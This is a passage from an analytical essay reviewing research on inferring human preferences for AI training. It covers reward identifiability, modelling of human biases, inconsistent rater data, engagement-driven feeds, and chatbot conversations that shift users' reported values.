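Suppose a person gets 4 units of pleasure from eating cake but loses 2 units to a stomach ache the next day. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating cake is worth 4 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 units more than skipping it. If the person follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they eat cake on 90% of evenings.

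An economist who sees only these choices commonly assumes that one action in each situation has a known reward. Suppose the economist sets the reward for skipping cake to 0 every day, including days with an ache. Cake then appears to be worth 2.2, because the estimate includes tomorrow's ache in the reward for tonight's cake. The model still fits the 90% perfectly. Rawat and Rust call assumptions of this kind "far from innocuous", and point out that an even simpler method also fits. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, here −0.11 for eating cake and −2.30 for skipping it, and can reproduce any behaviour of this kind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this results from the model itself, not from any particular way of estimating rewards.

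Suppose a pill prevents the ache. The person's true rewards then imply that they will eat cake on 98% of evenings, while the economist's version and the logarithms both still imply 90%. Watching the person with and without the pill would show that those two versions are wrong. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. They also cite a study in which researchers identified both the rewards and the discount factors by observing experts who plan over different horizons.

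These results assume that we know how the person turns rewards into choices. If we drop that assumption, the pill helps less. A person with the opposite rewards who chooses worse options more often than better ones would also go from 90% to 98%. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can therefore remain no matter how many environments we observe.

Choices can sometimes separate goals from false beliefs, though. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider someone who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure. The person wants the robot to arrive quickly. They prefer a clip in which it moves left, because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, next to the treasure. A program that assumed the person understood the grid would infer a large reward for being at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead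 give each clip the score

rewards during the clip + V(final position)

where V is how much reward the person expects afterwards. The mistaken belief then goes into V and leaves the rewards alone. Two clips that end in the same place have the same V, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the inferred rewards match the person's goals if two axioms hold. One is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. The other is that the person judges each clip by the future they imagine following it, under a single consistent view of how the world works and how the robot will act. We could find choices that no rewards and V fit, but a good fit would not rule out the self-defeating reading, which reverses the sign of both.

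### Deciding in advance what counts as a mistake

People regularly tell biases from values, and they often agree with each other. Almost nobody thinks the self-defeating explanation of the cake is as good as the others. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. These are called normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system would need such assumptions too. For example, we could assume that people don't pursue what they think is worst for themselves, which would rule out the self-defeating explanation.

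*Normative assumptions* uses anchoring to show how much our judgements of bias depend on context. Suppose a shopper in a quiet room offers more for a product after hearing a high random number. Almost everyone would call this a bias. If the shopper instead offers more after the seller compliments them than after an insult, this seems partly reasonable. If the seller also broadcasts the exchange to the world, paying less after an insult looks perfectly rational. The behaviour has the same form in all three cases: something other than the product changes the shopper's offer. We judge the cases differently because we think that public humiliation matters to people and random numbers don't.

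We could perhaps teach a machine many such judgements. The language model that Horter and colleagues used to spot biased ratings had presumably learned some of them from what people write. But the judgements differ between people and cultures, and *Normative assumptions* accepts that our stories about ourselves are inconsistent. Checking a machine's judgements against most people's would show us what people consider a bias, but watching the shopper could never confirm that those people are right.

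### Learning biases from data

A program might be able to learn human biases even if we can't list them all. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. Given a map and a set of rewards, the network predicts how a person would move. To infer the rewards from a person's behaviour, a program can adjust them until the predicted moves match the observed ones.

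Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers had to make assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they admit is a strong one, since people may have different biases in different areas. They then tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the program the person's rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, and it learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other version, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people are close to rational. They first trained the planner, a neural network, to imitate a perfectly rational agent, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

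The tasks were small mazes in which seven squares held good or bad rewards. The people were 12 kinds of simulated agent, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of them also made Boltzmann errors. To score each method, the researchers planned the best route using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward that route collected.

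| What the program assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann formula | 79.7% |
| Some rewards are known, and the planner is learned | 89.5% |
| The person is close to rational, and the planner is learned | 86.4% |
| No starting assumption about rationality, and the planner is learned | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the rational starting point, the program recovered almost none of the reward, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of a rational agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from rationality. It had apparently learned a planner and rewards that predicted well together, although the rewards were useless without that planner. Predictive accuracy therefore could not have confirmed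 that people are close to rational, because dropping that assumption improved the predictions.

Shah and colleagues concluded that their method's neural network loses more reward through inaccuracy than it gains by learning people's biases. When they replaced the network with an exact planner and the simulated person was rational, the program recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% and 88.5% for the two learning methods. Their conclusion seems too harsh as a summary of all their results. The exact planner did very well with biased agents that made no random errors, but it recovered only 8.7% of the reward from an otherwise rational agent with Boltzmann noise. Across all 12 kinds of agent it averaged 71.9%, well below both learning methods.

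Starting from the assumption that people are rational rules out the explanation that someone who eats cake every evening is self-defeating, but it also favours the explanation that they love cake over the one that they value health and give in each time.

### Learning from people whose goals we know

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict reward functions directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. They train it on examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind each. The behaviour doesn't have to make sense as an attempt to reach the goal, as long as it carries information about the goal.

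They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a target. The demonstrators only reached towards the target and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, some demonstrators always reached for a wrong position, in the extreme case the mirror image of the right one. The method still found nearly the best behaviour as long as each wrong position corresponded to a single goal. Examples with known rewards can therefore solve the problem of the self-defeating person, which no amount of unlabelled behaviour can.

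Schwarzer and colleagues also ran the method on the mazes from the 2019 study. For every kind of agent, it did at least as well as the earlier method with known rewards. They prove that, with enough examples and a flexible enough network, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate possible from the behaviour. New behaviour must come from the same mix of people and goals as the examples.

When different goals produce the same behaviour, even the best possible estimate is an average over those goals. Suppose 70% of the cake eaters in the examples score cake at 1 and the other 30% score it at −1. The method will give each new cake eater a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and an assistant using it will buy cake for all of them.

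The method also needs many examples. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the robot closed only 2% of the distance in the picking task when the demonstrations were both confusing and aimed at the wrong place. With 1,280 tasks and 10,000 labels in each, it closed 78%. When the labels didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the inferred rewards sometimes had loopholes the robot could exploit.

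All the labels came from a simulator whose rewards the researchers had written. To get labels for real people, we would need a group whose goals we already knew. We can reasonably claim to know a chess player's goal, which is presumably to win. But whoever labelled examples of people eating cake would have to decide which of those people were making a mistake, and the method would apply those judgements to everyone else. Observing more behaviour from new people could reveal that they differ from the people in the examples, but it couldn't show that the labels were right.

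### Assuming that people think efficiently

Resource rationality is the view that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. A person then uses whichever way of deciding gives the highest value of

expected reward − cost of thinking

Suppose that working out the best dessert each evening would improve it by 1 unit on average but take 2 units of effort. Sticking with cake would then be sensible, even on evenings when fruit would have been better. The view that people use their limited time and effort efficiently rules out some possible planners, including the self-defeating person, because finding the worst option and choosing it is never efficient, however little time someone has.

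It can also explain behaviour that looks random. Rawat and Rust describe a result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which learning about the options takes effort. If people gather the amount of information that best balances this effort against the benefit of choosing better, their choices follow the same logit formula that AI researchers use for noisy choice. On this account, our commuter sometimes takes the motorway because finding out more about the roads that morning wasn't worth the effort. The result covers only single choices, and extending it to a sequence would require tracking what the person learns from one choice to the next.

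We can test a particular version of the theory. If choosing cake is a mental shortcut, the person should reconsider it when the stakes rise or when someone else does the thinking for them. But we can't observe directly how much effort thinking takes, and many reward functions will fit if we are free to adjust that amount. Armstrong and Mindermann also object that working out which biases are efficient seems extremely difficult in practice, and that researchers who explain a bias as a good solution to our ancestors' problems falsely assume that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. A taste for cake may have helped people who were short of food, but that doesn't mean that someone today wants the calories. The theory depends mainly on the assumption that people's thinking serves their own goals, which we could test directly only if we already knew those goals.

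### Regret, reports and response times

If the person eats the cake and then says "I shouldn't have done that", most of us would take it as evidence of a mistake. *Normative assumptions* suggests that regret is one of the main reasons we think of ourselves as having particular goals, and that it helps us see ourselves as partly irrational. But expressing regret is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it as well. To use regret as evidence, we have to assume that it is usually sincere and that it tracks what the person values, which isn't always true. The cake lover may express regret because their friends are on a diet, and if someone regrets every choice they make, their regret doesn't help us tell which choices were mistakes.

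Asking people directly has the same limitation, because they lie and misjudge themselves. We could train a program on a database of statements labelled as true or misleading, but *Normative assumptions* points out that the labels would come from people too. Several kinds of report that agree would still be better evidence than one, provided they are not all wrong in the same way.

People tend to decide more slowly when they value two options about equally, so quickly choosing cake over fruit suggests either a clear preference or a habit, while a long pause suggests that the person is torn. But the pause doesn't show which option they should choose. A present-biased person who struggles before giving in to the cake may take just as long as a cake lover who briefly considers the fruit.

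In principle, we could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to lose to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will. Her call fits either goal, but if Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose.

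This would work only if the parts of the program labelled "cards" and "chance of winning" really represented those things. Human brains don't have such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out which activity represents winning and which represents wanting. Watching Alice in other games would help, for example when she already knows what Bob is holding. If she then folds her good hands and calls with her bad ones, most people would conclude she wants Bob to win, because they assume she wouldn't fail every time if she were trying to win.

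## Do the ratings and choices collected for AI training measure stable preferences?

Someone who prefers one chatbot answer today may prefer the other next week, for no reason that anyone could name. Developers seldom find out, because they rarely ask the same rater about the same answers twice. Methods for inferring what people want usually treat the behaviour they are explaining as fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann even assumed that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

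### Answers without opinions

Political scientists ran into this problem decades ago. Philip Converse's 1964 study used interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

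People's answers in 1960 were also as easy to predict from their 1956 answers as from their 1958 ones. If voters had been changing their minds gradually, their 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that on each issue some people held a firm opinion, while most of the others answered more or less at random. He estimated that under a fifth of voters held a firm opinion on whether government or private companies should provide things like housing and electricity. Researchers use the term non-attitudes for the random answers, which people with no opinion give, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

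In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) instead attributed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to the vague wording of the questions, after estimating how much error it introduced.

These two accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose 65% of people give the same answer twice. If everyone either has a fixed opinion or tosses a coin, then 30% have an opinion, because 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. But the agreement rate would be about the same if everyone had an opinion and reported it correctly 77% of the time, because 0.77² + 0.23² is also about 0.65. When opinion is evenly divided, a third interview wouldn't help, because under both accounts 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times.

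### Different scores for the same answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have put much effort into combining raters' preferences and very little into checking that the ratings are preferences at all. They looked for evidence in two datasets where the same person had rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

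The researchers used a program that measures text similarity to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the PRISM pairs (136 of 683) and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673).

Both figures probably overstate the problem. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the chatbot had given a different response, so a different score may have been appropriate. The PluriHarms prompts were never identical, and in some pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. I estimate from their breakdown that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the rater had given the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

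 Leaving those out would bring the PluriHarms figure down to about 20%.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of the similar pairs they had rated, which is hard to reconcile with an overall inconsistency rate of 20%. The 56% is close to the 55% that an appendix gives for a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, so the 56% and 20% figures seem to describe different data.

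The clearest evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored the same model's response to the same prompt twice, with identical wording each time. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

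Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these 44 pairs by what they thought had gone wrong. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form while answering. They attributed four to confusion or careless reading, such as when someone rated a chatbot 91 though it had only repeated the user's words. In the last case, they thought the rater had a real but unsettled view.

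| Content of the exchange | Non-attitude | Constructed | Confusion | Unsettled view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their categories capture something real, but they assigned the categories partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about that kind of content. They judged that nobody could hold one about how a chatbot greets people, so they were bound to class the greetings as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they could not observe what the raters were thinking and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also describe PRISM scores as judgements of whole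 conversations, so whatever came before the greeting may have affected its score.

The table also doesn't fit well with the researchers' main worry that ratings are least trustworthy on questions of value. All 25 non-attitudes concern small talk or facts. Only four of the 44 pairs involve ethics or politics, and they thought the raters had some basis for a preference in all four.

Because these pairs were selected for being inconsistent, they don't show how often raters contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often raters repeated their choices, but it covers only ten people. They compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. When they judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. In some of the other cases,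 they may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that gap could easily be chance, but it is in the direction the Boltzmann formula predicts. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the strong preferences.

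### Does the wording change the score?

Ghafouri and colleagues examined all seven pairs of similar prompts in PluriHarms to find out whether wording affects raters' scores. In three of the pairs, they judged the two prompts to be equally harmful. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of the comparisons within those three pairs.

Both prompts in one of these pairs are requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The first mentions "ignoring alarms", while the second mentions maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave the first a score of 100 and the second a score of 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such swings as constructed preferences, since the rater seems to have reacted to the phrasing. That is plausible, but maximising power output sounds more like an engineer's ordinary aim than ignoring alarms does, so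 the rater may have been responding to a difference in meaning.

In each of the other four pairs, they expected one prompt to score higher, for instance because it asked for more of a pupil's personal details. In 8% of comparisons, raters instead scored that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. With only seven pairs, the percentages also depend heavily on which prompts were in the dataset. Among the three equivalent pairs, the share of large swings ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for the reactor.

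### What happens without the inconsistent raters

Inconsistent raters can change the overall verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent raters also scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm.

For this analysis, they measured consistency in another way. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

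inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

This ratio is low when a rater gives similar scores to every prompt in a theme, but prompts in the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who scores five privacy prompts at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 may be carefully separating mild risks from serious ones, yet would tend to get a higher ratio than someone who scores all five at 90. This could explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher, since people who consider everything in a theme very harmful will give it high scores that vary little.

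The filter was also blunt, because the researchers split the raters at the median and so dropped half of them to remove the inconsistent ones. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Those add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both groups.

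A flipped verdict doesn't show which verdict was right. The researchers also didn't test whether training a reward model on the filtered ratings would improve it, which they call an open question. The filter could plausibly make a model worse if it discards the raters who draw the finest distinctions.

### Carelessness, noise and averaging

Inattention may not explain the raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that these persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. Research on other kinds of survey supports them. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies in which people choose between two options that differ in several ways, such as candidates for office or housing developments. When the same choice came up again moments later,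 people picked the same option only about 75% of the time. Even highly attentive people were often inconsistent. When the team asked 134 people to explain their answer to a repeated question, most replies were thoughtful, and nobody mentioned having seen the question before.

Better attention checks would remove some of the inconsistency, but probably not most of it. Choices like these require people to trade one feature against another, as a rater does when one answer is more accurate and the other is easier to read.

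In the PluriHarms data, averaging over many raters cancels out errors in some cases but not in others. For a pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the two averages differed by only one point because the increases and decreases cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, 24% did so, but the averages differed by 15 points. More raters would not remove that difference, because the second wording made people in general less alarmed.

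Comparisons have a further problem, which is that even purely random errors don't cancel completely. If people repeat their choice 75% of the time because of random slips, each answer is wrong about 15% of the time. Suppose 80% of raters really prefer answer A. The share who choose it will then be

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

Even with a million raters, 71% of the choices would favour A. A reward model fitted to these choices would put A ahead by about 0.9 in log-odds, when the true preferences imply 1.4. The model would still rank the answers correctly, but it would understate the strength of people's preferences, especially on questions where they make more mistakes. Clayton and colleagues show how to correct for this in surveys by using repeated questions to estimate the error rate. They find that the correction often strengthens a result but sometimes weakens or even reverses it.

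Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better statistical models of the errors exist, and that training on a weak preference can be defensible when someone chooses A in, say, 75% of contexts. But they object that a noise model treats an absent preference as a weak one. The 75% agreement rate and 71% share for A given above would also result if 46% of raters firmly preferred A, 4% firmly preferred B, and the other 50% had no preference and chose at random. Under the first account, 80% of raters prefer A.

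A model with a separate error rate for each rater could distinguish these cases if every rater had answered enough questions more than once. The lack of repeated questions therefore seems a bigger obstacle than the lack of models. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that standard noise models would struggle with the inconsistent raters' tendency to be lenient. This is less convincing, because a model can include a term for each rater's leniency, and the leniency may in any case come from how the study measured inconsistency.

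Collecting repeat ratings need not cost much. In the researchers' example, five raters each score 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, for a total of $5,000. Having them rate 5% of the items again would add $250. This would show which raters and items are unreliable but, as with Converse's voters, not always why.

### Consistent raters who mean different things

A rater can give the same score every time and still not be measuring what the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could be consistent, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values.

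PRISM's 1,500 participants also described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed these descriptions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found that truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the responses. But some people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. An answer that gave only the expert consensus would satisfy those who wanted expert opinion but disappoint those who wanted unpopular views included.

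People also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked, a distinction that a choice between two answers cannot record. These descriptions are rough evidence, because they averaged 40 words and two people who sorted a sample of them by the values mentioned agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49). But they suggest that some disagreement between raters arises because they read the instructions differently, which a developer could reduce by asking about accuracy, sources and balance separately.

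### Learning from choices or from instructions

If ratings are this unreliable, developers might do better to use people's choices instead. Ellis and Huang offer some support for this. The AI agent that saw people's past lottery choices matched 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for the agent that saw their written instructions.

However, an agent that knew nothing about the person already matched 65% of choices, so the past choices added nine points and the instructions six. Much of the success came from easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment. The two agents matched 99% and 95% of choices on those questions, compared with 66% to 70% on the rest. Giving an agent two past choices could work as well as giving it the written instructions, but only if the choices came from the harder questions or from those designed to produce Allais-type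 reversals. Two easy choices were not enough, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

Each person had four chances to show this kind of reversal, in either direction. A quarter showed none, and the two agents did about equally well for these people. Each additional reversal lowered the match rate by 2.6 points for the agent that saw choices and by 4.1 points for the agent that saw instructions.

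Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have preferences that are harder to put into words. Someone who maximises expected utility only has to describe how much risk they will accept, while someone who chooses as prospect theory predicts would also have to explain how they weigh probabilities, which few people could do. But reversals can also come from choosing at random. A person who tossed a coin on every question would show two reversals out of four on average, and no agent could predict their choices well. No question appeared twice in exactly the same form, so we can't tell how many of the reversals were random. Randomness doesn't obviously explain why the instructions fared worse than the choices, though, so Ellis and Huang's suggestion is probably at least partly right.

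When one agent predicted better than the other, only 56% of people picked the better one to act for them, mainly because they were wrong about which would do better. 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. People who trusted their own instructions expected the agent based on them to do better, but on average the agent based on their choices did.

An agent given both a person's choices and their instructions still has to decide which should count. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The same person could therefore get different decisions depending on which model acted for them.

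### Predicting a choice and serving the chooser

Scoring an agent against a person's later choices rewards it for copying the person's mistakes. For example, a person who shows an Allais-type reversal chooses a certain prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but then chooses a 20% chance of the larger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller one. An agent that predicts both choices gets a full score, while one that maximises expected utility can match only one of them because it has to be consistent across the two questions.

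Many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment revised such choices. If this person would do the same, the agent with the lower score may have made the choices the person would stand by after thinking them over. Their written instructions could be better evidence of what they would stand by than their choices are, particularly if they wrote down a rule and then failed to follow it. If the person would keep both choices after thinking about them, the agent with the higher score served them better. The match rates are the same in either case, so they can't show which case applies.

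## What if an AI system changes the preferences it learns from?

An agent scored on predicting a person's choices can raise its score by making those choices more predictable. If the shopping assistant suggests cigarettes every evening, the smoker may buy them more regularly, and the assistant's forecasts will improve. A method that treats tastes as fixed would count this improvement as a better estimate of what the smoker wants.

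### Are tastes fixed?

Stigler and Becker (1977) made the best-known case for fixed tastes in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no arguing about tastes"). They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They accepted that they could not prove this directly, but argued that economists who attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste have stopped explaining it, while those who assume fixed tastes keep looking for a change in prices, incomes or skills.

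For example, people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker suggest that these people wanted musical appreciation all along, which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds up the skill, a form of what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. Appreciation then takes less listening time to produce, so people consume more of it.

Heroin works the other way, because each dose reduces the euphoria from later doses. Suppose a dose that once gave 10 units of euphoria now gives 4, and the user takes two doses to get 8. Heroin use has doubled and euphoria has fallen, but the user's taste for euphoria hasn't changed. On this account, someone who foresaw this and took heroin anyway would be worse off if we stopped them. Stigler and Becker similarly argue that advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, but not their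 tastes.

Behavioural researchers have found that what people want changes with their state and history. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which hunger and arousal changed how impatient people were and how they judged risks, and others in which people persisted with a failing plan because they had already invested in it. Stigler and Becker could explain much of this without saying that preferences change. They might say that a hungry person has a constant desire for comfort, and that food currently supplies more of it. But if we can always add another hidden price or another kind of capital, the theory becomes as hard to refute as one that lets us redescribe the options.

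Whether we say the assistant strengthened the smoker's taste for cigarettes or reduced some stock of capital matters less to an AI designer than to an economist. Under either description, the assistant changed what the smoker will choose later.

### When more time means less value

Even a system that does not change people's preferences can misread them. Online platforms commonly choose content by predicting engagement, such as clicking, replying or continuing to watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

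Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. If the user visits the platform at all, the averages are

value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

items seen = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here v is what an item is worth to the reflective self, and W is what the user could have gained by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self keeps going with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items the user sees after that, each of which has no value to the reflective self and takes time worth W elsewhere.

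Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Reflective self wants more (q) | Impulsive self keeps going (p) | Items seen | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A platform can double the length of a visit from 10 items to 20 by making its content more moreish, which makes the visit worthless to the user, or by offering content that holds the reflective self's interest, which doubles the visit's value. The platform sees 20 items either way. If it makes the content in the first case any more moreish, the user, who foresees what a visit will be like, stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

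Moreish content can also be better content. If v rises with moreishness, say as 2 + 0.4p, the value of a visit rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls. A platform would therefore also be wrong to remove all moreish content.

The platform in this model earns nothing from engagement and aims only to make its users happy, so the problem comes from how it interprets their behaviour. Data on whether people return would help, since they come back only if they expect a visit to be worth something, but it wouldn't distinguish a visit worth 1 from a visit worth 20. The model also assumes that only the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't derive assumptions of this kind from behaviour.

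### What people said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

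Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking picked, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, the preference was reversed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the ranking picked expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the tweets it picked left people feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking. So engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, but the results don't support the broader complaint that people dislike what such feeds show them.

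Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the feed was about as hostile towards those opponents as the engagement feed. People may sincerely want to read attacks on the other side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might find civil tweets from opponents that readers would welcome. When the researchers chose the less hostile of equally rated tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise.

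It is less clear that feeds permanently change people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which a different ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over up to three months. Kanwal and Tran cite another in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Both findings could be right, since leaving a platform is a much bigger change than reordering its feed.

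### The cost of steering a feed

Users could try to teach the system what they want by ignoring its more tempting suggestions. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) worked out when this is worth the effort. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Her reflective self decides whether to accept a suggestion, and her impulsive self determines how long she listens. The algorithm maximises listening time, so it favours the singer.

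Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. If she refuses the singer, she gets nothing this time but 10 on each later occasion. If she accepts, she gets 8 every time. When she values each occasion at γ times the one before, refusing pays only if 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali expresses this as the number of steps she has to look ahead:

required horizon = r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

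If the singer were worth 9, the listener would need to look 10 steps ahead to steer the algorithm. A listener who looks fewer steps ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm never learns what she would rather hear. This result applies when other listeners' behaviour has already pushed the algorithm strongly towards the singer, and steering is easier when it hasn't.

A button for expressing disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it lowers her utility by 1 and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. She gives up less while the algorithm learns, because she can signal what she wants with the button and still accept the singer nearly half the time.

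Shirali assumes that listeners know what each kind of music is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of listener behaves. Real users would probably find steering harder. The burden of steering also falls most heavily on people with present bias, who presumably most need a feed that doesn't tempt them.

### Can talking to an AI model change what people value?

The listener's interests stay the same throughout Shirali's model. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that a short conversation with a chatbot changed the values people reported. In the experiment, 200 American adults advised strangers on three real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, most of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models not to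 recommend anything or advocate any values. A control group instead read a fixed set of considerations written by AI.

Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. This difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI.

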